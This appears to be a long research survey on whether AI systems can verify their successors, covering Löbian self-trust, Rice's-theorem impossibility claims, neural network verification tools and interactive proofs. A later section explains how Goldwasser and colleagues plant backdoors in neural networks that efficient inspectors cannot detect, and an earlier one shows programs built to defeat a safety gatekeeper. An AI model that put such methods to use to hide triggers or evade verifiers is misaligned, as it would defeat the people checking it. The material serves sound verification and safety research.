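In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a way to weigh arguments that fall short of proof. Whereas a proof checker gives no estimate of whether a claim is true until it receives a valid proof, a "heuristic estimator" would always give a best guess based on the arguments it had received so far, and would revise that guess when it received more.

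For example, a number near N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between x and x + 2 being prime, we can multiply and guess 1/(ln N)² for both. Known corrections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise this by about 30%. The same method gives the same first guess for x and x + 1, but for x greater than 2 the guess falls to zero once we learn that one of the two numbers is always even.

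Suppose an estimator sees an argument that a good argument for X exists, but doesn't see the good argument itself. An estimator that trusts itself would raise its estimate of X immediately. The equivalent for a formal theory would be to prove "if X is provable, X is true" for every statement X, which by Löb's theorem would make the theory inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues think an estimator might avoid this problem, because it can treat the existence of the argument as a reason to believe X without becoming confident that "if there is such an argument, X is true".

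They sketch how such an estimator could come to believe that ZFC is consistent:

1. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a ZFC proof that those axioms are consistent.
2. The estimator counts the existence of these proofs as a reason, so it is almost certain that each finite set is consistent.
3. There are only countably many finite sets of axioms, so it is almost certain that all of them are consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is almost certainly consistent too.

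This would be the step that PA could not take with Goodstein's theorem. But Christiano and colleagues describe this part of their paper as speculative, and they know of no estimator that meets even their six basic requirements. The sketch also has the same weakness as Artemov's selector proofs, because an inconsistent ZFC would prove the statement in step 1 too.

### Trust as not wanting to change the other

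Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions instead of beliefs. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to make any of a specified list of modifications to the other agent, it would not prefer to make any of them. The definition also applies to a person who could alter an AI system, and to an AI system that could manipulate a person.

An agent can trust its successor in this sense without proof, but that trust may be misplaced. A parent that wrongly believes its successor is perfect does not want to modify it. The theorems below describe when an agent would be content with its later self, but they don't establish whether it should be.

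Many agents would want to change how they make decisions. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the flip, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

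Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations, so it pays the $10. Demski and colleagues prove three theorems about such agents, in what they call preliminary sketches.

The first is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, covering every possible observation, in one calculation. If success depends only on what the agent does, and not on how it thinks, then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. This is correct but has little to do with trust, because the agent leaves no decisions to a later self. It also does not account for the Vingean principle that a parent cannot predict in detail what its successor will do.

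UDT 1.0 considers each decision separately, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press a button twice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and get only $5. The second theorem assumes that such problems do not occur. As Demski and colleagues admit, the agent then trusts itself only because it has assumed that its decisions are good.

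In the third theorem, the agent has to reason about its later self. It considers a modification that would force one particular later action:

1. Forcing the action is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later action.
2. That combination is worth no more than making a good choice now and leaving the later choice to a calculation that looks for the best combination.
3. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, and an assumption about coordination ensures that this gives the same result as the calculation in step 2.
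4. So forcing the action is no better than leaving the later self alone.

The agent never has to know what its later self will do. But step 2 depends on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value). Under this assumption, the agent values "whatever my calculation picks out as best" at least as highly as the best option it could name.

Suppose the agent thinks that later action A is worth 9 and B is worth 7. It expects its later self to work this out and choose A, but sees a 10% chance that its later self will miscalculate and choose B. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so the agent would rather force A now. The Faith in Joint Argmax assumption rules this case out, and so excludes the most ordinary reason a parent could have for distrusting its successor, which is that the successor might make a mistake.

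Demski and colleagues make a similar point, comparing the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also requires that each modification change only one later decision and trigger no further modifications. An agent might still make a modification that it considers just as good as making none.

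A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the agent's trust in its later choices to be off by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow in the proof, so any preference the agent has for modifying itself is at most ε. In the example above, ε is 0.2. The paper also shows that, under further conditions, the average error tends to zero for an agent that repeatedly makes similar decisions and learns from the rewards.

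The agent's average error can be small even if it is occasionally badly wrong. For example, if it were badly wrong only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on up to round one million, it would make just seven large errors in a million rounds. But it might make one of them when deciding to rewrite itself permanently.

To guarantee the best result without assumptions about how different decisions affect one another, the agent must also try every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It can test ordinary actions with the same effect instead of making permanent rewrites, but this doesn't help if one of those actions is itself disastrous. The proofs also assume that parent and successor share one set of probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when the successor has its own, as a newly designed successor would.

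### A successor's value as one more estimate

Christiano later questioned whether this problem needs a special solution. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an AI system that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. When it considers building a successor, it can estimate how good the world would be with that successor just as it estimates anything else. If it does not systematically guess too high or too low, it will give the successor the right weight in its decisions.

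On this view, self-trust doesn't need an axiom. People trust their own judgement, to the extent that they do, because they have seen how often it is right. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own opinions like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that further information can override. Suppose an agent learns that it gives 49% to the sentence "I give this sentence less than 50%". It can see that the sentence was true and revise that probability, without needing to find one that will still be right after it has thought about it.

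He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to such an AI.

One objection is that designers might fail to give the first AI some valid pattern of reasoning. The AI would then treat that pattern as a mistake and build successors that also reject it. Christiano replies that a system that aims to predict accurately will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to good predictions, including the laws of arithmetic. This seems right for reasoning that experience can test, but it is less clear for an axiom such as the consistency of ZFC, where only an actual contradiction would show that the axiom was wrong.

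A bigger limitation is that Christiano starts from a system that already shares our values. His argument shows that such a system wouldn't need a proof to choose successors sensibly, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the first system shares those values. Unbiased estimates can also be far off in a particular case, and human-level judgement may be poor when the successor is much more capable than any human.

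### Ten changes or a billion

Fallenstein defends proofs because an agent may rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite had less than a 1 in 100 billion chance of changing the agent's goals, the agent would have at least a 99% chance of keeping them through a billion rewrites.

Experiments cannot show that a risk is that small. Nor can they recreate the situation that matters most to Fallenstein, in which an early rewrite affects what the system does once it is vastly more powerful and has spread through the solar system. Fallenstein knows of only one way to be confident enough about such abstract claims, a computer-checked formal proof. The system would still use probabilities for the physical world. It would prove how its code behaves on ideal hardware, then separately estimate the chance that real hardware fails.

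Christiano thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13. By then its methods for designing AI are so much better that the original safety work is obsolete. So today's researchers need to worry about tens of changes at most. Developers can also batch small changes. If they wait until a batch would improve efficiency by 30%, they work at no less than 1/1.3 of the speed they could have had, a loss of under 25%.

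If each change fails independently with the same probability p, the chance that n changes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Risk per change | 10 changes | 1,000 changes | 1 billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.999% | 99.9% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.99999% | over 99.9999% | 99% |

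Much of the disagreement therefore depends on n, the number of changes. Good engineering might be enough for ten changes, but if each change carries a one-in-a-million risk, failure is practically certain over a billion changes.

A track record alone can hardly justify trust in a line of even ten successors. To keep the total risk of failure to 1%, each successor can carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. It takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk is that low, and a line of ten successors provides ten. Developers can test each successor on thousands of tasks, but those tests measure its performance and may reveal little about whether it would keep its goals in a new situation.

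In addition to the track record, Christiano argues in the Arbital essay that the dangerous kind of bug is rare, because it would have to change a program's goal and hide the change while leaving the program working almost exactly as intended. He adds that earlier versions could watch their successors at work, and that several separate monitoring systems are unlikely to fail at once. These are sensible reasons to expect a low risk, though he gives no figure.

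Batching alone doesn't reduce the risk. Suppose developers put a billion small edits into ten batches, and each edit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals. Each batch of 100 million edits will almost certainly contain a bad one. Batches help only if testing the whole batch catches the bad edits, or if the risks are not independent. Christiano expects related changes to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, if the only possible failure is a shared mistake that spoils every edit, a billion edits are no riskier than one.

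Proofs benefit from the same effect. A proof cannot bring the total risk down to 1 in 100 billion, because the specification might be wrong or the checker might have a bug like those in Lean. But if all billion rewrites use the same specification, the risk that it is wrong counts only once. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in the specification therefore adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of the whole chain.

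The risk can also shrink from one change to the next, as with Scrivens's gates. If the first change has a 0.5% risk and every later change has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 1% even if the chain never ends. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested using statistical methods that bound the total risk over very long periods. When Muehlhauser raised this suggestion, Fallenstein agreed that it would allow slightly larger risks at some steps. But most steps would still have to be extremely safe.

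Christiano may be right that the first ten changes don't need proofs, but a chain that continues long after them is safe only if each generation is better than the last at checking its successors, by enough to keep the total risk small. He expects more capable systems to be better at checking, but their successors will also be more complicated and harder to check. Neither his argument nor Fallenstein's settles whether the ability to check successors will grow faster than the difficulty of checking them. If later generations use proofs about how their successors will reason, they will face the Löbian obstacle again and will need something like Fallenstein's unspecified κ or a fixed checker to get around it.

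## Claims that no algorithm can verify an advanced AI

Some writers expect that if later generations of AI rely on proofs about their successors, they will face a limit more general than the Löbian obstacle. They argue, mostly from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, that no algorithm can verify an advanced AI system. But the theorem concerns algorithms that must be right about every program, and a parent AI usually has to approve only one.

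### Rice's theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code produces that output. "Never outputs a negative number" is semantic, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Henry Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

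The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that takes another program's code and uses the algorithm to decide whether that program halts when given its own code. Our program would then loop forever if the other program halts, and halt if it doesn't. Given its own code, our program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction.

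Rice's theorem then takes a few more steps:

1. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property instead.)
2. Let Q be a program that has the property.
3. Given any program M and input w, write a new program that first runs M on w and, if this ever finishes, treats its own input exactly as Q would.
4. If M halts on w, the new program behaves like Q and has the property. Otherwise it never outputs anything and lacks the property.
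5. An algorithm that decided the property for every program could therefore decide whether M halts on w, which Turing ruled out.

### All programs and one chosen program

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, so a verifier can avoid that limit by reasoning in a stronger theory. Rice's theorem still applies to the stronger verifier, because it is still an algorithm. But Rice's theorem does not make any particular program impossible to verify. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether all its outputs are even, yet a one-line proof shows that a program that doubles whole numbers gives an even output for each of its infinitely many inputs.

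Yudkowsky and Herreshoff note in their 2013 paper that an AI's designers choose its program, so they can choose one they are able to prove things about. Programmers have done this with complex software. The CakeML compiler and seL4, a small operating-system kernel, both have machine-checked correctness proofs. CakeML was proved correct even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary compiler is correct.

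A program also doesn't have to be predictable to be verified. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a parent that cannot predict which numbers its successor will write to the registers can still use a fixed checker to make sure they are right.

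In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses Löb's theorem to argue that a less powerful system cannot prove a more powerful one reliable, and the halting problem to argue that no algorithm can determine whether a superintelligence will do harm. In the first argument, Haider confuses logical strength with general ability. The second argument comes from a paper about arbitrary programs.

### Containing a superintelligence

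In that paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021. The proof is short:

1. Take any program M and input w.
2. Write a program that runs M on w with no connection to the outside world and then, if M halts, carries out an instruction that harms people.
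3. This program harms people exactly if M halts on w. An algorithm that could always predict harm could therefore solve the halting problem.

To apply the theorem to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, that its input (the state of the world) could contain any program, and that its instructions include one that harms people. They conclude that no control strategy can stop a superintelligence in every case where it would do harm and still let it run in all other cases.

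However, simulating a program is different from carrying out its instructions. A simulator that can only show numbers on a screen could run the program in step 2 without harming anyone. The theorem would apply to an AI system that carried out the instructions of every program it found, including the harmful ones, but a designer has no reason to build such a system.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. A strategy that blocks every action it cannot prove harmless may be perfectly safe, but it fails their definition because it also blocks some harmless actions. They reject formal verification because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgement about how useful a restricted system could be and does not follow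 from their theorem.

Even the program in the proof is easy to contain, because an operator could let M run and stop the program before it reaches the harmful instruction. In practice, a monitor would have to recognise harm among ordinary actions, because real harm does not come from one labelled instruction. Specifying what counts as harm is a serious problem, but a solution to the halting problem would not help with it.

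Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most marks a machine with a given number of states can write on an empty tape before it halts. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. No algorithm can solve the problem for every number of states, but in 2024 an online collaboration solved it for five, with a proof checked with the Coq proof assistant. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the similar point that Alfonseca and colleagues' argument does not rule out practical work on AI safety.

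### Machines that always halt

In the peer-reviewed paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but think developers can still build aligned ones. In their model, a "judge" function labels each output acceptable or unacceptable for its input, and an AI is aligned if all its outputs are labeled acceptable. They propose starting with a few components proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. This produces infinitely many aligned systems but leaves out many others.

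Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to halt within a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network does so, because each layer performs a fixed amount of computation. If its inputs are all L bits long, a computer could in principle run the judge on the network's output for each of the 2^L possible inputs. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit. A computer checking 10^18 inputs a second would finish in two weeks, but an 80-bit input is only ten characters of text.

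Melo and colleagues claim that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can also decide its other properties. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite, which is why the fixed input length is essential. For any program M, consider a second program that takes a number n, runs M for n steps and outputs something unacceptable if M has halted by then. The second program always halts, but it is aligned if and only if M never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every M whether it halts.

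Their other proposal avoids this problem by having a judge check each output separately. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. This works for inputs of any length, as long as the AI and the judge always halt. The design resembles the suggester-verifier agent of Fallenstein and Soares, with a judge in place of a proof checker.

Someone still has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty. A judge of single outputs may also miss the combined effect of many. The researchers warn that when an AI agent runs a language model in a loop, the whole agent may never halt and may not satisfy a judge designed for single outputs. They suggest adding a counter that eventually forces the agent to stop, but acknowledge that halting makes it possible to check alignment without guaranteeing it.

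### Finite hardware and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint without peer review, replies that restricting AI to finite machines does not remove the difficulty. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Some statements are true in every finite structure but not in every infinite one, such as "if people stand in a line, somebody is last". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure:

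1. A finite table, with one row per step, can record a program's complete run up to the point where it halts.
2. For any program M, a first-order statement can describe such a table.
3. If M never halts, no finite table fits the description, so the negation of the statement is true in every finite structure. If M halts, the negation is false in at least one.
4. An algorithm that listed all the statements true in every finite structure would therefore eventually identify every program that never halts. Simply running programs identifies those that do halt, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

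Gumbau Mezquita takes the finite structures to be hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only to algorithms that must handle every possible statement. The statement about the line covers all finite structures and is still easy to prove. A developer may likewise be able to prove that a particular program is safe on any amount of hardware. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that an exhaustive search can verify any one fixed structure, although this would take impractically long for some specifications.

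Gumbau Mezquita then considers an AI that rewrites its own code by a fixed rule to produce its next version. For certain rules, the paper proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. The rule must give programs that behave alike next versions that also behave alike, and it must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never answers must count as unsafe, and so must its next version. Under these conditions, whether a program matches its next version in safety is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

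That much is correct. But Gumbau Mezquita goes on to conclude that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will have a safe next version, and that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A simple example contradicts both conclusions. Suppose that a program is safe if it answers every input with a positive whole number, and that the rule works as follows:

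- If the current version answers 1 to input 0, the next version answers 0 to everything.
- If the current version gives any other answer to input 0, the next version adds 1 to all the current version's answers.
- If the current version never answers input 0, the next version never answers anything.

This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. Yet anyone who knows that the current version is safe can run it on input 0 to find out whether the next version will be safe. If the first version always answers 2, the later ones always answer 3, 4, 5 and so on. The behaviour changes with every version, but a short induction proves that they are all safe.

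Other rewrite rules have unpredictable effects. Suppose the next version answers an input n only if the current version has not answered 7 to any input up to n. The next version is then safe only if the current version never answers 7, and no algorithm can decide this for every safe program. So no single method lets a parent predict the effects of every rewrite rule, but the parent can choose a rule with predictable effects. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would limit its self-improvement. Milawa imposes a similar restriction by requiring a proof for each new checker.

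Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising one AI with another only moves the problem to the supervisor, because a supervisor that can understand a general AI's full behaviour must be a general AI too. But a supervisor that only checks proofs doesn't need general ability. Lean's kernel, for example, checks proofs without it. Gumbau Mezquita treats requiring proofs as a separate strategy, with the drawback that it prevents the AI from performing safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

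### Cases with no short description

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), another preprint that has not been peer reviewed, is about single decisions instead of whole programs. Each "instance" consists of an input, the AI's output and a policy, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car. The Kolmogorov complexity of an instance is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million zeros.

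Let T be a sound theory whose proofs a computer can list. Hasan proves that, for all n beyond some point, T does not prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and x has complexity greater than n". The argument follows one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

1. Suppose T proves such a statement for a large n.
2. Write a program that goes through T's proofs until it finds a statement of this form for n, and then prints x.
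3. The program has to contain only T's rules and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n.
4. The complexity of x is therefore at most about that length, which is less than n when n is large. But T is sound and has proved that the complexity is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above any given complexity. But the theorem rules out only a proof that x is both compliant and complex, and T may still prove that x is compliant. For example, if the policy requires the AI to repeat its input exactly, a checker only has to compare the input with the output, however random they are. In general, if a computer can check whether an instance complies, a theory like PA can prove compliance for each compliant instance by reproducing the computation.

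Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This may well be a good design, but the paper's argument does not support it, because if T could not prove that an instance complied, nobody could attach a proof in T.

### Programs from an untrusted designer

A limit like the one Hasan describes does hold for whole programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), also a preprint without peer review, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether to run each program an AI assistant submits. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can catch any unsafe program by running it for long enough, but it has no general way to establish that a program is safe. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and perform the forbidden operation if it finds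 one. To certify this program, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of checkable rules fails to certify some safe program that is only slightly longer than the rules. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If the rules certified the program, it would be unsafe. Sound rules therefore never certify it, so its search never succeeds and it is safe. Someone who knows that the rules are sound can add a rule that certifies this program, but the enlarged set fails to certify another safe program, much as trust in T+1 requires T+2.

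A verifier that rejects every program it cannot certify as safe will reject some safe programs but never admit an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to an operating-system kernel only if it can prove them safe. Such a verifier needs to be able to certify every program it is required to admit, but not every safe program.

The task is harder if the gatekeeper must give a correct verdict on every program. Suppose each program may run for at most a million steps. The gatekeeper could run the program in isolation for that long and observe the result, but it can't always get the right answer much sooner by reading the code. A program could run the gatekeeper on the program's own code and, if the verdict comes well before the limit, do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted.

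Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs built to defeat them. Seven were wrong at every time limit, and only the one that ran each program for the full time was right. By contrast, only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every known unsafe one. These random programs had at most 24 instructions, so they are weak evidence about AI systems. A successor could also be more like the adversarial programs than the random ones if its designer optimised it to pass the gatekeeper's checks.

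A similar argument applies to memory. Suppose a checker is always right about programs that use at most m bits of memory. A program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts needs only somewhat more memory than the checker. If this program fit in m bits, the checker would be wrong about it, so the checker must need nearly m bits or more. A parent therefore cannot have a method that is right about every successor with appreciably more memory than its own, and adding axioms does not change this. But a parent that is allowed to refuse designs can approve a much larger successor if the designer supplies a proof short enough for the parent to check.

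## Neural networks checked by verifiers of equal computing power

Rice's theorem does not prevent a verifier from checking a trained neural network whose inputs have a fixed length. Like Melo and colleagues' judge, the verifier could in principle check a property such as "never gives output 7" by trying every input. Peano arithmetic can reproduce those calculations, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not prevent this either, even when the verifier is a network of the same size.

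The obstacle is time, as it was with certificates for a successor's short proofs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has 7,399 digits. No computer can try them all, so a verifier needs a faster method.

### Why the worst case is hard

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative numbers into 0 and leave other numbers unchanged. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considered how hard it is to decide whether any input within given limits makes such a network produce an output within given limits, such as a forbidden range. The paper showed that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but a fast method of finding such an input whenever one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is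 known.

One of those problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses like "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Katz and colleagues turn any such list into a network:

1. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not x₃" as 1 − x₃.
2. For each clause, it adds up the three parts to get s, and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s). The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is.
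3. It adds up the results for all the clauses. The total equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole list.

A fast method of deciding whether the network can reach that total would therefore solve 3-SAT. The construction must also exclude inputs such as 0.5. The test that Katz and colleagues give for this accepts 0.5 as printed, but it is easy to fix by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0. For x between 0 and 1, this holds only if x is exactly 0 or 1.

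A parent usually hopes that no input produces a forbidden output. A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but most researchers expect that some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

### What verifiers handled in 2026

Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the calculation is linear and easy to search, but there are 2^300 combinations of on and off. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

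*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. Tools like this calculate bounds to avoid checking most combinations of ReLUs being on or off. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, a ReLU that receives x − 2 is always off, so the tool can ignore the case where it is on. The tool splits the problem only on ReLUs that could be either on or off, and often on just a few of those.

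In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Nearly a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, some of which allowed only one pixel of the image to change. But α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 problems about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the organisers of that test had removed the images that a basic method could verify.

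How hard a network is to verify can depend more on how it is built than on what it computes. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, by making ReLUs that were always on or always off less predictable. Designers can also train networks to be easy to verify, although this tends to reduce accuracy. One such image classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value would make the label wrong. A wider version was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, up from 6.6%.

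The verifiers make mistakes too. The competition counts a "safe" answer as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, answered "safe" for all 200 transformer problems, but the organisers of that test had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a wrong answer would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their results. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs of safety that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, which its creators wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude. Vibecheck made no known errors, but its record on past problems doesn't prove that it is correct.

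Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. For one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples. A stricter safety margin, which removed all the wrong certificates found in testing, reduced this to 40%. Because the margin comes from experiments, even these certificates are not proofs. They also cover only one predicted word, far less than a parent would need to certify about a successor.

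### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Unlike the networks discussed so far, a network may be designed to deceive its verifier. For example, a company might hire someone to train a network, and the trainer might plant a backdoor, a hidden way to make the network give whatever answer the trainer wants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to do this.

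The first works for any network and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone with the public key can check the signature:

1. The trainer first trains an ordinary classifier.
2. The trainer adds a component that treats some digits of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is valid, the network gives the trainer's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives the ordinary classifier's answer.

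An inspector who can only test inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. If the signature scheme is secure, no polynomial-time method can do this except with negligible probability, so the inspector may fail even with much more computing power than the trainer. But someone who can read the network's parameters might notice the added component.

The second method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the full network and its training data. It applies to networks with "random features", whose early parameters the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. To insert the backdoor, the trainer secretly draws these parameters from a slightly different distribution. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any polynomial-time test gives practically the same results on altered and clean networks.

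Refusing to approve doubtful networks is little help here, because an efficient inspector that never approves an altered network must also reject practically every clean network of this type. If it approved clean ones at all often, its approvals would distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. That is correct for a detection method that must work on every classifier, but it does not show that a backdoor can be hidden in every kind of network from someone who reads its parameters. The second method of planting a backdoor also depends on the trainer's control of the random numbers. A company that chose those numbers itself and repeated the training could check whether it got the same network, but this would require about as much computing power as the original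 training and a trainer willing to disclose the procedure.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company can sometimes make a backdoor in a neural network useless without knowing whether the backdoor is there. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows this using ideas related to random self-reducibility. A problem is random self-reducible if we can work out the answer for any one input from the answers for random inputs.

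For example, suppose the correct answer for x is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, and an altered network gives the right answer except when x is 5. To get the answer for 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 40, and queries the network on 40 and on 40 + 5, or 45. The network returns 78 and 12. Subtracting the first from the second gives −66, and adding 101 gives 35, which is 7 times 5. Each query is a random number, so it is unlikely to be the one that triggers the backdoor.

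The user must know that the correct answers follow a linear rule, but doesn't need to know the rule itself ("multiply by 7") or the network's parameters. The network must also be right about most inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues stress that their defences depend on the correct answers having suitable properties, whatever network the attacker supplies. Nobody knows a similar rule for questions such as whether a plan is safe, so this defence is not yet available for most of what a parent would ask a successor.

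### How a weak verifier can check a stronger prover

A verifier that can question the other side is in a much better position than the inspector of a backdoored network, who gets no help from the trainer. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier of a claim. The verifier must finish in polynomial time and may choose its questions at random. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two standard requirements. If the claim is true, an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier, and if it is false, no prover has more than a tiny chance of doing so.

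Suppose a successor has two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and it is unsafe only if x is 1 and y is 0. The expression x(1 − y) is 1 for that setting and 0 for the other three, so adding it up over all four settings gives the number of unsafe ones. An honest prover claims that the total is 1:

1. The prover leaves x open and adds up the expression for y = 0 and y = 1. The result is x, which it sends to the verifier.
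2. The verifier checks that the values of this expression at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. They do, because 0 + 1 = 1. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 37. The prover must now show that, with x = 37, the total over y is 37.
3. The prover sends the expression for x = 37, which is 37(1 − y).
4. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 37, and picks a random number for y, say 5. The prover's expression gives 37 × (1 − 5) = −148.
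5. The verifier puts x = 37 and y = 5 into the original expression, also gets −148, and accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that no setting is unsafe. It must send a straight line in each round, and the values of its first line at 0 and 1 must add up to 0, so it cannot send the true line, x. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier picks the crossing point, the prover has to defend another false total in the second round, where the same argument applies. The verifier accepts the false claim only if one of its two random numbers is a crossing point, which has a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%. If the verifier runs the whole test three times, the probability falls below 1 in 100,000.

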